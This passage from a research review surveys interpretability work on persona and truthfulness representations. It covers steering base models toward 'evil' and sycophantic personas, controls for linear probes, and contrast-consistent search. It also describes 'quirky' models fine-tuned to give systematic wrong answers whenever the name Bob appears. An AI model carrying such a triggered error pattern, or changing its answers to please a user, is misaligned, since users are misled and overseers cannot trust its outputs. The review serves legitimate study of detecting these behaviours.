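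Steering is stronger evidence than probing because it shows that a direction can change the output. It does not show that the model relies on that direction in normal use, since strong steering may produce activations that no real text would. The outcome measure also limits what steering can show. If a judge rates only how malicious a passage sounds, a change in vocabulary could raise the rating as much as a change of speaker. To test a direction thought to represent careful authors, a researcher would need to check the passage's facts as well as its tone.

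### Getting persona text from a base model

A base model continues a system prompt like any other text, so researchers have to write the opening of a document in which the persona would naturally appear.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues mainly used third-person character sketches. One begins "Alex operates with a chillingly clear intent: to cause harm", and its counterpart describes an Alex who promotes human wellbeing. Each prompt follows a sketch with the start of a situation, such as Alex finding his neighbour's lost wallet, and the base model continues the text. The researchers combined 20 situations with five pairs of sketches and averaged the activations over the words the model generated. The drawback is that Alex is a character inside the text, like the landlord in the forum post. A narrator who calls his intent chilling presumably disapproves of it, so the resulting vector may represent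 writing about a malicious person, as a crime reporter does.

In the dialogue format, the prompt gives a few short scenes in which Alex answers friends and colleagues either cruelly or kindly, then a new scene that stops just before his reply. This comes closer to capturing a speaker with a trait, but the model may copy the tone and subject of the sample replies. It may also keep writing past Alex's reply, as in one example of steered text where it adds the horrified reaction of his friend Peter. If the average includes such passages, the vector mixes two speakers.

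In the narration format, the model reads a few example stories and continues a neutral opening about a person who gains access to private information. Leading chat models often refused to write the malicious examples, so the researchers drafted them with a version of Llama 3 8B modified not to refuse, and edited them by hand. Any difference in style between the malicious and harmless examples would end up in the vector.

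A vector depends a good deal on the format used to make it. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues made a vector for evil from each format, the cosine between any two was below 0.5. (The cosine is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Yet each vector also worked on the other formats. Without steering, the judge's average score for evil in dialogues was 1.3 out of 100. The dialogue vector raised it by 18.8 points, the sketch vector by 21.5 and the narration vector by 25.5. One explanation is that each vector combines a shared part with a part specific to its format. With a cosine near 0.5, pushing an activation by 2 along one vector also moves it by about 1 along the other, which might be enough to produce the effect.

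Lu and colleagues used first-person openings, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", to investigate what a direction represents in a base model. They took a direction from a chat model, steered the matching base model with it and collected 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength. A judge then sorted the completions into categories. These openings have the advantage of leaving the speaker unspecified, but they favour the kinds of document in which people introduce themselves. The judge's categories covered estate agents, life coaches, psychics and dating profiles. Speakers in such documents may also describe themselves differently from how they behave.

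Researchers can also study how a base model represents personas by giving it text to read. Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the answers that its chat version had written in each role, and recorded the base model's activations. For every role, the base model's vector had a cosine above 0.99 with the chat model's. The comparison is fair because both models process identical words, but it shows how the base model represents a persona in text that it did not write and might never write. The cosines may also overstate the match, because the vectors are averages over many tokens. Such averages tend to have a large part in common whatever the text, which raises the cosine. The first three principal components, which Lu and colleagues computed after subtracting the average over roles, had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 between the two models.

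Most of these methods rely on a judge to discard failed outputs. Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept only passages that scored above 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. In the evil experiments, 72% of passage pairs passed with character sketches, 28% with narration and 14% with dialogue. This filter favours evil that a chat model easily detects, so it tends to remove subtle or ambiguous cases before anyone computes a vector. If the same judge also scores the steered text, the way it scores the trait affects both the vector and the test.

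The researchers checked the judge against human raters, who agreed with it in 91% of comparisons. These were easy cases, because each paired a passage the judge had scored below 20 with one it had scored above 70. The researchers also built vectors with a second judge from a different developer, and these had cosine similarities of at least 0.93 with the originals for all four traits. The choice between these two judges therefore made little difference to the vectors, although both judges could share a bias toward theatrical villains.

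### How topic can pass for an author

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 forum answers, 500 by careful authors and 500 by careless ones. Of the careful authors' answers, 450 are about medicine and 50 are about astrology. For the careless authors, the numbers are reversed. Suppose also that the model's activations represent the topic but not the author.

If the careful authors in the training data write mostly about medicine, a probe trained to detect careful authors will find the direction for medicine. It will be right 90% of the time on held-out answers with the same mix of topics. When the researcher steers along that direction, the model will write more about medicine, and a judge may well rate the result as more careful. Both results will appear to confirm that the model represents how careful an author is, even though the probe is detecting medicine.

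Most standard controls would not reveal the mistake. If the researcher shuffles the labels and trains again, accuracy falls to 50%, as it would for a genuine author probe. Steering in a random direction doesn't change the judge's ratings. Testing on new authors wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because new careful authors also tend to write about medicine. Testing on a different topic would. On answers about cooking, half of them by careful authors, this probe would do no better than chance.

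Jackson and colleagues tested whether a probe still works on subjects it wasn't trained on. They used three families of prompts, two about language teaching and academic practice in engineering and one about subjects such as ethics and social theory. When they trained a probe on one family and tested it on another, accuracy was above 84% for five of the six pairings. It fell to 59% when they trained the probe on one of the teaching families and tested it on the theory family.

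The researchers also trained a classifier on the words of the texts alone. In cross-validation on the training texts, it got only 37% right, compared with 50% for guessing. They took this as a sign that the activations held information that the wording did not. The design of the experiment may explain the low score better. Each prompt template produced three British and three Chinese texts on the same subject. If one British text is set aside, two British and three Chinese texts on that subject remain, so a classifier that matches texts by subject will tend to choose the wrong answer. Topic can therefore hide a real difference between authors, as well as create a false one.

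### Other controls and what they catch

Shuffling the labels checks the procedure. Jackson and colleagues' nationality probe averaged 49.9% over 100 shuffles, which suggests that uneven groups or a faulty split did not cause its high score with the real labels. But shuffled labels follow no pattern that could carry over to new texts, so even a very powerful probe should fall to chance. The check therefore cannot show whether the probe is computing too much of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations.

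Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a test for that problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They were probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. Their control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in training and test sentences. Because the tags were random, a probe could get them right only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

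| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and far more on the meaningless one. This is the main argument for keeping probes small, and linear if possible. The control task can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second layer were more selective (31.4 points against 26.0).

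In work on authors, individual writers take the place of words, so a researcher could give each writer a random label and include texts by the same writers in both the training and test sets. High accuracy would mean that the probe can recognise individual writers and memorise a label for each, so it might also be detecting "careful authors" by recognising particular people. Testing on writers absent from the training set removes that possibility.

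*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the random tags in control tasks reveal only what the probe can do. A model's activations encode which word they belong to, so success on the random tags also depends on the activations. The paper tested a probe that uses prompts in place of a separate classifier, and it got 74.5% of the random tags right. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

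High selectivity also doesn't prove that the activations encode the property a probe is meant to detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats it as a sign that they do. But in the forum example, the topic probe beats its shuffled-label baseline by 40 points even though the activations contain nothing about authors.

A better control preserves the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position in a chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether a model's internal state, patched in from a given position, will succeed. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success. All 50 main probes beat this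 control.

The same idea would show that the topic probe detects only the topic. If the researcher shuffles the careful and careless labels within medicine and within astrology, 90% of the medical answers still carry the label "careful". A probe trained on these labels would again score about 90%, so the selectivity would be about zero.

In their steering experiments, Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared each real vector with two controls applied at the same layer and strength. One was a random direction. The other was derived from the same passages as the real vector, but with each label flipped with probability one half. Across four traits and five checkpoints, the real vectors had effects three to ten times as large as those of the controls. The controls sometimes changed the text too. For sycophancy, they lowered the judge's score in 8 of 10 cases, so comparing the real vectors only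 with unsteered text would have missed this effect.

These results show that not every push of that size makes the model sound evil. They are weaker evidence of what the vector represents, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost any other direction. A direction for grim subject matter would probably also have beaten both controls. A closer comparison would use a vector made from texts on different subjects by the same writers, such as journalists who write both murder reports and gardening columns.

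## Truthful and untruthful authors

Pretraining text contains contradictory claims. The US Centers for Disease Control says that most studies suggest COVID vaccines are safe, while the conspiracy site InfoWars says that contaminants in them can trigger cancer. A model that only copied how often claims appear would repeat the more common one. Yet researchers can often tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true, even though the training text isn't labelled as true or false. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models come to represent truth by learning to recognise reliable and unreliable kinds of author. The conference version, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024), reports the same experiments except one on how the network computes its answers.

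"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" defines truthful text as text consistent with facts that most experts in a field accept. Untruthful text is plausible falsehood that circulates in the training data, such as a conspiracy theory. The definition excludes mistakes that a model makes up itself. The trait is closer to reliability than to honesty, because the author's sincerity doesn't matter. A man who believes his own false post linking vaccines to cancer is untruthful in this sense, and so is a landlord who says his building was inspected when he knows it wasn't.

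### From persona to author to text

Joshi and colleagues assume that text comes about in two steps. A persona $\lambda$, meaning a group of similar authors, gives rise to a particular author $\theta$ with certain beliefs and a certain style. That author then produces the text $x$:

$$\theta \sim p_{\text{agent}}(\theta \mid \lambda), \qquad x \sim p_{\text{text}}(x \mid \theta)$$

They call a text's author an "agent", a term they take from Andreas, and an agent may be a whole organisation. In their example, the BBC and the New York Times share one persona, and InfoWars and a similar site share another.

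The mixture formula for predicting the next word had only one level, the authors. A second level, groups of authors, lets a model predict what an author will write on a subject where it has never read that author. Suppose half of all authors are right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, whatever the subject. A new author makes one medical claim, which is true. The odds that this author belongs to the reliable group rise from 1:1 to 9:2, and the chance that the author's next claim, about finance, will be true rises from 55% to 77%. If accuracy in medicine were unrelated to accuracy in finance, the chance would stay at 55%.

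Joshi and colleagues hypothesize that language models infer from the context whether the author belongs to a truthful or an untruthful group, represent this in their activations and write accordingly. They also hypothesize that models can do this only if truthful authors in the training data share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. They deliberately leave open which features these are, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute by testing any single one. A "truthful persona" could therefore turn out to be little more than a shared writing style.

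### Predicting truthfulness from the question alone

To test the first part, they used *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans), a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. In the original paper, people answered truthfully 94% of the time and the best model 58% of the time. Larger models generally did worse, as one would expect if they were better at imitating people, although later work found that truthfulness rises again beyond a certain size.

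Joshi and colleagues gave these questions to Alpaca, a version of the LLaMA base model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They recorded its activations at each token of the question, then let it answer. A language model fine-tuned to rate TruthfulQA answers labelled each answer as truthful or not. The researchers trained linear probes on half of the questions to predict the label from the activations, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with 20 random seeds.

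The probe did best at the 17th layer, with a weighted F1 score of about 65%. (F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. The weighted version averages the F1 scores for truthful and untruthful answers according to how common each is.) The score was at chance on the instruction that precedes every question and rose as the model read more of the question.

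This result is modest, since random guessing would score about 50%. Joshi and colleagues also report a best accuracy of roughly 70%, but Alpaca gave more untruthful answers than truthful ones. If 39% of its answers were truthful, as in the fine-tuning test below, a probe that always predicted "untruthful" would be right 61% of the time.

Joshi and colleagues checked the probe separately on the six largest categories and found above-chance scores in all but one. Predictions were much better for economics than for stereotypes. The probe therefore recognises more than the category, but it may still be detecting subjects on which Alpaca does well, because a category such as health covers many subjects and Alpaca may know more about some of them than others.

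Joshi and colleagues think the probe probably picks up style or false presuppositions. For example, "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" presupposes that the vaccine kills people, whereas "Are COVID vaccines safe for humans?" does not. This need not count against the hypothesis, because a false presupposition is good evidence about the kind of document a question appears in, and a reader would use it in the same way. But a probe that detects presuppositions would also succeed if the model had learned only that loaded questions tend to get bad answers, and had formed no wider estimate of the author.

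Another possibility is that the probe measures Alpaca's confidence. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions to predict, again before the model answered, whether its answer would be correct. They used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, most of them chat-trained. The probes also worked on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, but not on mathematical word problems. In models that sometimes replied "I don't know", probe scores were low when they gave that reply. Asking which country Hungerford is in gives no hint of whether the author is reliable, so such questions differ in whether the model knows the answer, and Joshi and colleagues' probe may well detect the same thing.

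Alpaca is also an awkward choice for testing a claim about pretraining. Its prompt presents a question followed by an instruction-following assistant's response, and fine-tuning taught it to write as that assistant. A base model would be freer to treat the question and answer as written by the same conspiracy theorist. The probe result is therefore only indirect evidence about base models, and it could underestimate or overestimate what they do.

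### Fine-tuning on unrelated questions

If truthfulness depends on a shared persona, training a model to be truthful about a few subjects should make it more truthful about others, even when the facts are as unrelated as whether blood type influences personality and whether one day's weather reflects the climate. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, with either truthful or untruthful answers, and tested it on the remaining 164. They also tested it on 83 questions they adapted from a separate collection of misconceptions in the BIG-bench benchmark. As controls, they fine-tuned Alpaca on equally large samples from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two ordinary question-answering datasets that should improve its question answering without favouring either persona.

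| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human ratings | BIG-bench misconceptions, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 32 | 54 |
| Truthful answers | 74 | 58 | 59 |
| Untruthful answers | 10 | 7 | 31 |
| TriviaQA | 24 | 15 | 45 |
| MS MARCO | 38 | 21 | 49 |

The figures are percentages of truthful answers, rounded to whole numbers, and the researchers did the human ratings. The 95% margins of error are 4 to 8 points on TruthfulQA and about 10 points on the smaller BIG-bench set. On TruthfulQA the effect is large in both directions, and the human ratings show the same pattern with lower percentages. Truthfulness also improved in categories that the researchers had left out of the training set, such as misconceptions or specialised subjects like law and medicine. Fine-tuning on 20% of the questions worked as well as fine-tuning on 80%. Even 20 examples in the prompt,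 with no change to the parameters, increased truthfulness substantially, although 10 did not.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning maps whatever persona the model infers to the truthful one. The model changes quickly, which fits their conclusion, because selecting a persona it already has should take less data than teaching it a new one. But the model could also quickly learn a superficial habit, such as answering "no". Joshi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that many TruthfulQA questions contain false presuppositions and that "no" is often the correct answer.

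Later work on the benchmark makes this worry more serious. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) shows that a simple decision tree can reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a reply from the benchmark's creators, says that they designed it for answers in a model's own words, and that one can often find the right option in the multiple-choice version because the wrong ones are paraphrases of each other. Alpaca wrote its own answers, so it could not use that trick, but it could use cues in the wording of individual answers. *judging by the cover* lists six such cues, including length, hedging and whether an answer opens with a negation. A logistic regression on these six can tell true answers from false ones in a two-option version, also without the question. Alpaca's fine-tuning targets came from the benchmark's reference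 answers, so it could have learned to contradict the question and hedge.

The BIG-bench results are more informative, because a habit specific to TruthfulQA would help less there. Truthful fine-tuning raised the score by only five points, well within the margin of error. Untruthful fine-tuning lowered it by more than 20 points, which is too large to dismiss. So the evidence that an untruthful way of answering carries over to new material is considerably better than the evidence that a truthful way does. (A similar spread from narrow training to wider behaviour appears in work on emergent misalignment.)

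In the TriviaQA control, training on correct answers to ordinary questions also had an unexpected effect, lowering Alpaca's truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 39% to 24%. Perhaps the model learned to accept a question's premise, since the premises of trivia questions are nearly always true. If so, much of the change in these experiments was in how readily Alpaca challenged a question. That readiness could be a feature of truthful authors, but it is much narrower than a persona.

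### Invented arithmetic

The second part of the hypothesis concerns the training data. Joshi and colleagues could not rearrange Alpaca's, so they trained small four-layer transformers on equations from invented agents. Each equation consists of an agent's name, an operator, two numbers and a result. Every operator has two readings, and the researchers chose one at random to be the "true" one. For example, the true reading of one operator adds the first digit of $x + 4$ to the first digit of $y + y$, while the false reading adds the last digit of $y + y$ to the first two digits of $x$. For 17 and 26, the true reading gives 7 and the false reading gives 19. A truthful agent uses the true reading with a probability between 0.8 and 1, and an untruthful agent with a probability between 0 and 0.2.

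The first experiment used four agents and between 8 and 20 operators. One version of the data had a truthful persona, with two agents truthful on every operator and two untruthful on every operator. In the other version, each agent was truthful on a different set of operators. The researchers trained a probe to predict, from the activations at the equals sign, whether the network's answer would be true. They trained it on half of the operators and tested it on the other half. The probe did better on the data with a truthful persona, whatever the number of operators.

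They take this as support for the second part of the hypothesis. But the probe could have succeeded without any representation of a group. In the data with a persona, an agent that is truthful on half of the operators is truthful on the rest, so a probe only has to recognise the agent's name. In the data without a persona, a probe that relies on names would fail because they don't predict truthfulness on new operators. Leaving some agents out of the probe's training set would have been a better test.

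In the second experiment, which bears more directly on the question, agents A, B and C appear in the training data with all four operators. Agents D, E, F and G appear only with the first three, so the network has to predict how they would use the fourth. T stands for mostly truthful and U for mostly untruthful.

| Operator | A, B, C with a truthful persona | A, B, C without one | D, E, F, G in both versions |
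|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T, T, U | T, U, U | U, U, U, T |
| 2 | T, T, U | T, U, T | U, U, T, T |
| 3 | T, T, U | U, T, U | U, T, T, T |
| 4 | T, T, U | U, T, T | Not in training |

Joshi and colleagues ran this ten times with different operator definitions. When A and B formed a truthful group, the network predicted that G, who had been truthful throughout, would also be truthful on the fourth operator, and that D would be untruthful. Results varied much more between runs for E and F, whose records were mixed. Without the group, this pattern was absent, and the network even predicted that G would be untruthful. The researchers attribute this to G's resemblance to A, who is truthful on the first two operators but untruthful on the fourth.

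This is the kind of experiment needed to distinguish a shared estimate of the author from separate sums of cues. Evidence about an agent from three operators changed the prediction for a fourth, although no training example had paired the agent with that fourth operator. A network with a separate record for every pair of agent and operator would have had no basis for this change. The explanation for G also suggests that the network forms the shared estimate by matching the new agent to a familiar one and then copying that agent, which would give a truthful persona only when the training data contain one.

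The researchers chose which reading to call "true", and the network receives no other sign of which one it is. If they had swapped the two labels, the network would have learned the same thing under another name, so the result doesn't depend on truth. The experiment shows that authors who agree on many matters can form a group in a model's predictions, but it doesn't show whether reliable sources on the internet form one such group.

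The 2023 version also looks inside the network to test whether it infers the persona first and computes only the matching answer, or computes both answers and then chooses. The researchers trained one probe to read the true answer from the last layer and another to read the false one, then tested them on the fourth operator. For D, the most untruthful agent, the probes read the false answer with 96% accuracy and the true one with 93%. For G, they read the false answer with 79% accuracy and the true one with 100%. Control probes for the answers to unrelated operators reached only 24% to 48%. The network evidently computed both answers for every agent. It could then choose between them based on the agent, which would also explain why truthful fine-tuning works quickly, since the model would only have to change its choice. These results come from a four-layer network, so they don't show whether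 large language models work the same way.

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their setup differs from real text in other ways. Each equation starts with a token naming the agent, so the network never has to infer who is writing. True and false answers are about equally hard to compute and, unlike real experts, truthful agents agree on nearly everything.

### Tests on base models

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) turned the persona hypothesis into a simpler claim, that true statements tend to occur near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. Their artificial texts consist of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality" and "British". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise the generator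 draws both at random. A model that has memorised the facts can use the first attribute to find out which kind of text it is reading. With a large number of possible attributes, this improves its prediction of the second one by

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho) \log_2 (1-\rho)$$

bits. The gain is one bit when half of the texts are false, but only 0.08 bits when 1% are. Even at 1%, the small transformers learned to separate true texts from false ones. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and a linear probe could detect falsehood from around batch 7,500. At about the same time, the networks became less confident of the correct second attribute after a false first one.

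The artificial texts have no style, so the networks cannot have used it. The pretrained models cannot have used style either, because every sentence in their tests follows the same pattern and only the truth of the earlier sentences varies. Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama 3 8B complete statements about which language a person speaks. The probability it gave to the correct answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones. Steering the model from its average representation of false statements towards its average representation of true ones tended to make the correct answer more likely, even with the false statements still in the prompt.

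They also examined checkpoints of the base model Pythia-6.9B. Each test had four statements, and the first three, which served as context, were either all true or all false. After 1,000 training steps, the model could complete almost none of the facts, and a probe could not tell true contexts from false ones. At step 20,000, the model completed 66% of the facts, and the probe had an AUC of 0.75, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen true context above a randomly chosen false one 75% of the time. By the end of training, these figures were 88% and 0.83. False context also made the model more uncertain about its next prediction, and this effect kept growing after its recall of facts had levelled off.

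This is the best evidence here that a base model uses the truth of earlier statements when it predicts later ones. Tracking only style and topic would not explain why the model changed its answer. It is less clear that the model infers an author. Ravfogel and colleagues made their false statements by swapping in the wrong language, which produces errors that hardly anyone believes. A model might represent a run of such errors as the work of an unreliable writer, or equally as a list of deliberately wrong answers. To distinguish these, a researcher could check whether the errors also change the model's predictions about other traits of unreliable writers, such as how often they cite a source.

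It is also uncertain how strongly falsehoods cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues measured this in 2,913 news articles, using labels for whether each event certainly happened or certainly did not. About 2.1% of the events were labeled as certainly not having happened. Two events from the same article both had this label twice as often as chance would predict, but if one event in an article has it, the chance that another does is still only about 4%. The label is also a poor stand-in for falsehood, because it applies to events that the text presents as not having happened. For example, a planned strike would get the label if an article accurately reported that it did not take place.

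Other work casts doubt on the idea that a single persona governs truthfulness on all subjects. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of true and false statement, such as facts about the world, facts within fiction and logical inferences. They found some directions that worked for every kind and others that worked for only one. In the chat model Llama 3.3 70B, steering along a direction specific to one kind made correct answers more likely, while steering along the general direction made results slightly worse. If a general truthful persona controlled what the model wrote, the general direction should have worked at least as well. But this is evidence against such a persona only if the general direction represents it, and a direction that separates true statements from false ones need not represent the author.

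Ying and colleagues also compared base models with their chat versions on cases where a model changes its original answer, right or wrong, to agree with a user. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected this with an AUC of 0.74 in two Llama base models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. This suggests that base models represent pleasing the user somewhat more like other kinds of falsehood than chat models do. That would make sense if pretraining had grouped several forms of unreliable writing together, though an AUC of 0.74 is still weak detection. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, a 2026 paper that builds on Joshi and colleagues, starts from the idea that a probe for the persona might carry over better between different kinds of falsehood.

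### A preference for truth without authors

A model might also come to prefer true answers for a reason unrelated to who is writing. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so different people's errors may not reinforce each other. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training transformers from scratch on math problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one, and nothing in the text identified an author.

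Earlier studies usually compared the correct answer with one incorrect answer. That comparison favours the correct one automatically. If a model gives half of its probability to the correct answer and divides the other half among ten errors, the correct answer will beat each error by ten to one, even though the model has no overall preference. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with all the errors together:

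$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score exactly 50%. When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59%, and the three smaller ones showed no preference for the correct answer. When the errors all came from one consistent false rule, no model preferred the correct answer. The largest scored 48.8%, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length. One false rule of a different design did produce a preference for the correct answer, with a score of 55.6%, and he has no explanation for this.

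So prediction training can produce a preference for truth even when there are no authors to infer, but in these experiments the preference was small and mostly disappeared when the falsehoods were consistent. Many of the falsehoods in TruthfulQA are consistent because they are misconceptions that many people repeat in much the same form. Inconsistency among errors therefore would not explain why a model rejects them. The model might reject them because it recognises the kind of author who repeats them, but only if the context favours a more reliable author. Authors who all believe the same myth also form a persona, and a base model has as much reason to learn that persona as the truthful one.

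## Whether a truth probe reads the model's knowledge or the author's belief

Researchers train a truth probe on statements they have labelled true or false, but the labels don't determine what the probe detects in the model. Suppose a travel blogger believes that the capital of Australia is Melbourne, while most people would guess Sydney. On the blog, the sentence "The capital of Australia is ..." has three plausible endings. "Canberra" matches the model's *stored knowledge*, the information in its parameters that lets it answer correctly in at least some contexts. "Sydney" matches common opinion. "Melbourne" matches an *attributed belief*, which is what the model represents an author or character as thinking.

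For most training sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France", the three agree, so a probe could score well by reading any of them. Which one it reads matters for the truthful-persona hypothesis. If the probe classifies Melbourne as the correct answer when the blogger is writing, that would be evidence that the model represents authors' beliefs. Classifying Canberra as correct would show that the facts remain available whoever is writing, but would leave open whether the model represents the author at all.

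### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search, a probing method that needs no labels and is meant for questions whose answers people can't check. It uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
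2. Record the activations for both. From each, subtract the average over all texts with the same ending, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "Yes".
3. Fit a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, by minimising the average over all questions of

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

4. Average $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ to get the probability that the answer is yes.

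The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, because it adds 0.25 to the loss for each question when both probabilities are 0.5, but only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. The loss stays the same if true and false are swapped throughout, so Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested its method on six models and ten datasets. Averaged over five of the models (the sixth had trained on most of the datasets), the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. For the base model GPT-J, the three figures were 61.7%, 56.0% and 78.1%.

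Burns and colleagues also began some prompts with incorrectly answered questions, to test the probe in an unreliable context. Most of the models were unaffected. The accuracy of answers from UnifiedQA, a model fine-tuned for question answering, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seems to have read knowledge that the unreliable author didn't affect, although the unusual format may have caused the drop, since a footnote in the paper reports a similar effect from correctly answered questions. The result also depended on which activations the probe used. On those from the part of UnifiedQA that writes the answer, the probe's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

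### Probes that pick up a character's opinion

An author's beliefs can follow the same logic as the truth. Someone who thinks the Earth is flat also thinks it false that the Earth is round, so a probe for that person's beliefs would satisfy contrast-consistent search equally well. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, even one unrelated to truth, such as whether the question has an even number of words. The probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't.

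The proof does not show that a linear probe could compute such a property from real activations, or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In one, they gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Probes trained without labels had previously separated positive reviews from negative ones, but with the added words their accuracy fell to chance, and many of them separated prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed" instead.

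In the next experiment, the prompt included a character's opinion, "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again assigned at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but not the sentiment of the review. However, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe could do this without reading a belief. Each text in a pair ended with "positive" or "negative", so the probe could simply detect whether that word matched the one in Alice's opinion. The prompt also introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The person who then writes "I think it is" would presumably copy her too, so the experiment can't separate Alice's belief from the speaker's.

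A third experiment left out the explicit opinion. Alice sorted sample texts by topic. She sorted them correctly unless the topic was a company, in which case she gave a wrong answer because she dislikes capitalism. The contrast-consistent probes differed only in their random starting values, and on new texts about companies, almost half of them predicted the wrong answer Alice would give. Two other unsupervised methods still mostly found the correct topic. The contrast-consistent probes' result is better evidence that a probe can follow a character, because Alice had given no opinion on the new text for the probe to match.

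Probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the correct answer was still in the activations alongside Alice's. Farquhar and colleagues argue that adding more logical requirements to the search would not help, because features for other people's beliefs would meet them too. Many such features would help a model predict internet text, including ones for political groups, superstitions and famous people. Burns had suggested that there would be few enough to list and check one by one, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt this.

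### Models trained to err when Bob is named

Labels avoid some of this ambiguity, provided the test includes an author who is wrong. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) created such an author by fine-tuning eight base models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using a separate copy of each model for each of 12 kinds of question. The target was the correct answer if the prompt contained the name Alice, and a systematic mistake if it contained Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Some prompts contain direct questions about belief, such as whether Bob thinks a city is in the Northern hemisphere, which he judges by its longitude.

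The researchers then trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob, using only questions on which the two disagree. Early layers held little information about the answer. In the middle layers, the probes mostly still gave the correct answer while the model answered as Bob. In later layers, some probes switched to Bob's answers. The best method scored 89% on a scale where 0% corresponds to a probe fitted to Bob's mistakes and 100% to a probe fitted to Alice's answers in her own prompts. It scored 75% when the researchers trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest.

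The later layers still contained the truth on Bob's prompts, but a direction learned from Alice's prompts no longer reliably found it. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on Bob's prompts with correct labels, it could predict the truth from the last layer with an AUC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's.

The reverse transfer, from Bob's prompts to Alice's, also suggests that the model represents two separate answers. Probes trained on Bob's mistakes did not track the model's output when tested on Alice's prompts. The model may therefore compute Bob's answer even when the prompt names Alice, much as Joshi and colleagues' four-layer network computed both the true and the false result for every invented agent.

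Contrast-consistent search scored 54% on Bob's hard questions when fitted to Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when fitted to prompts with both names. This agrees with Farquhar and colleagues' results. The method finds the truth more reliably when the text contains no second viewpoint that it could find instead.

Bob is a simple author, with one name and one rule per dataset. Fine-tuning on Alice's correct answers may also have made the truth easier for a probe to read than it is in an ordinary base model. One dataset is close to the Canberra case, because Bob assumes a region's most populous city is its capital. But the models barely learned this mistake, so the dataset can't show whether a probe tracks the facts or a common misconception.

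### Wrong examples in a base model's prompt

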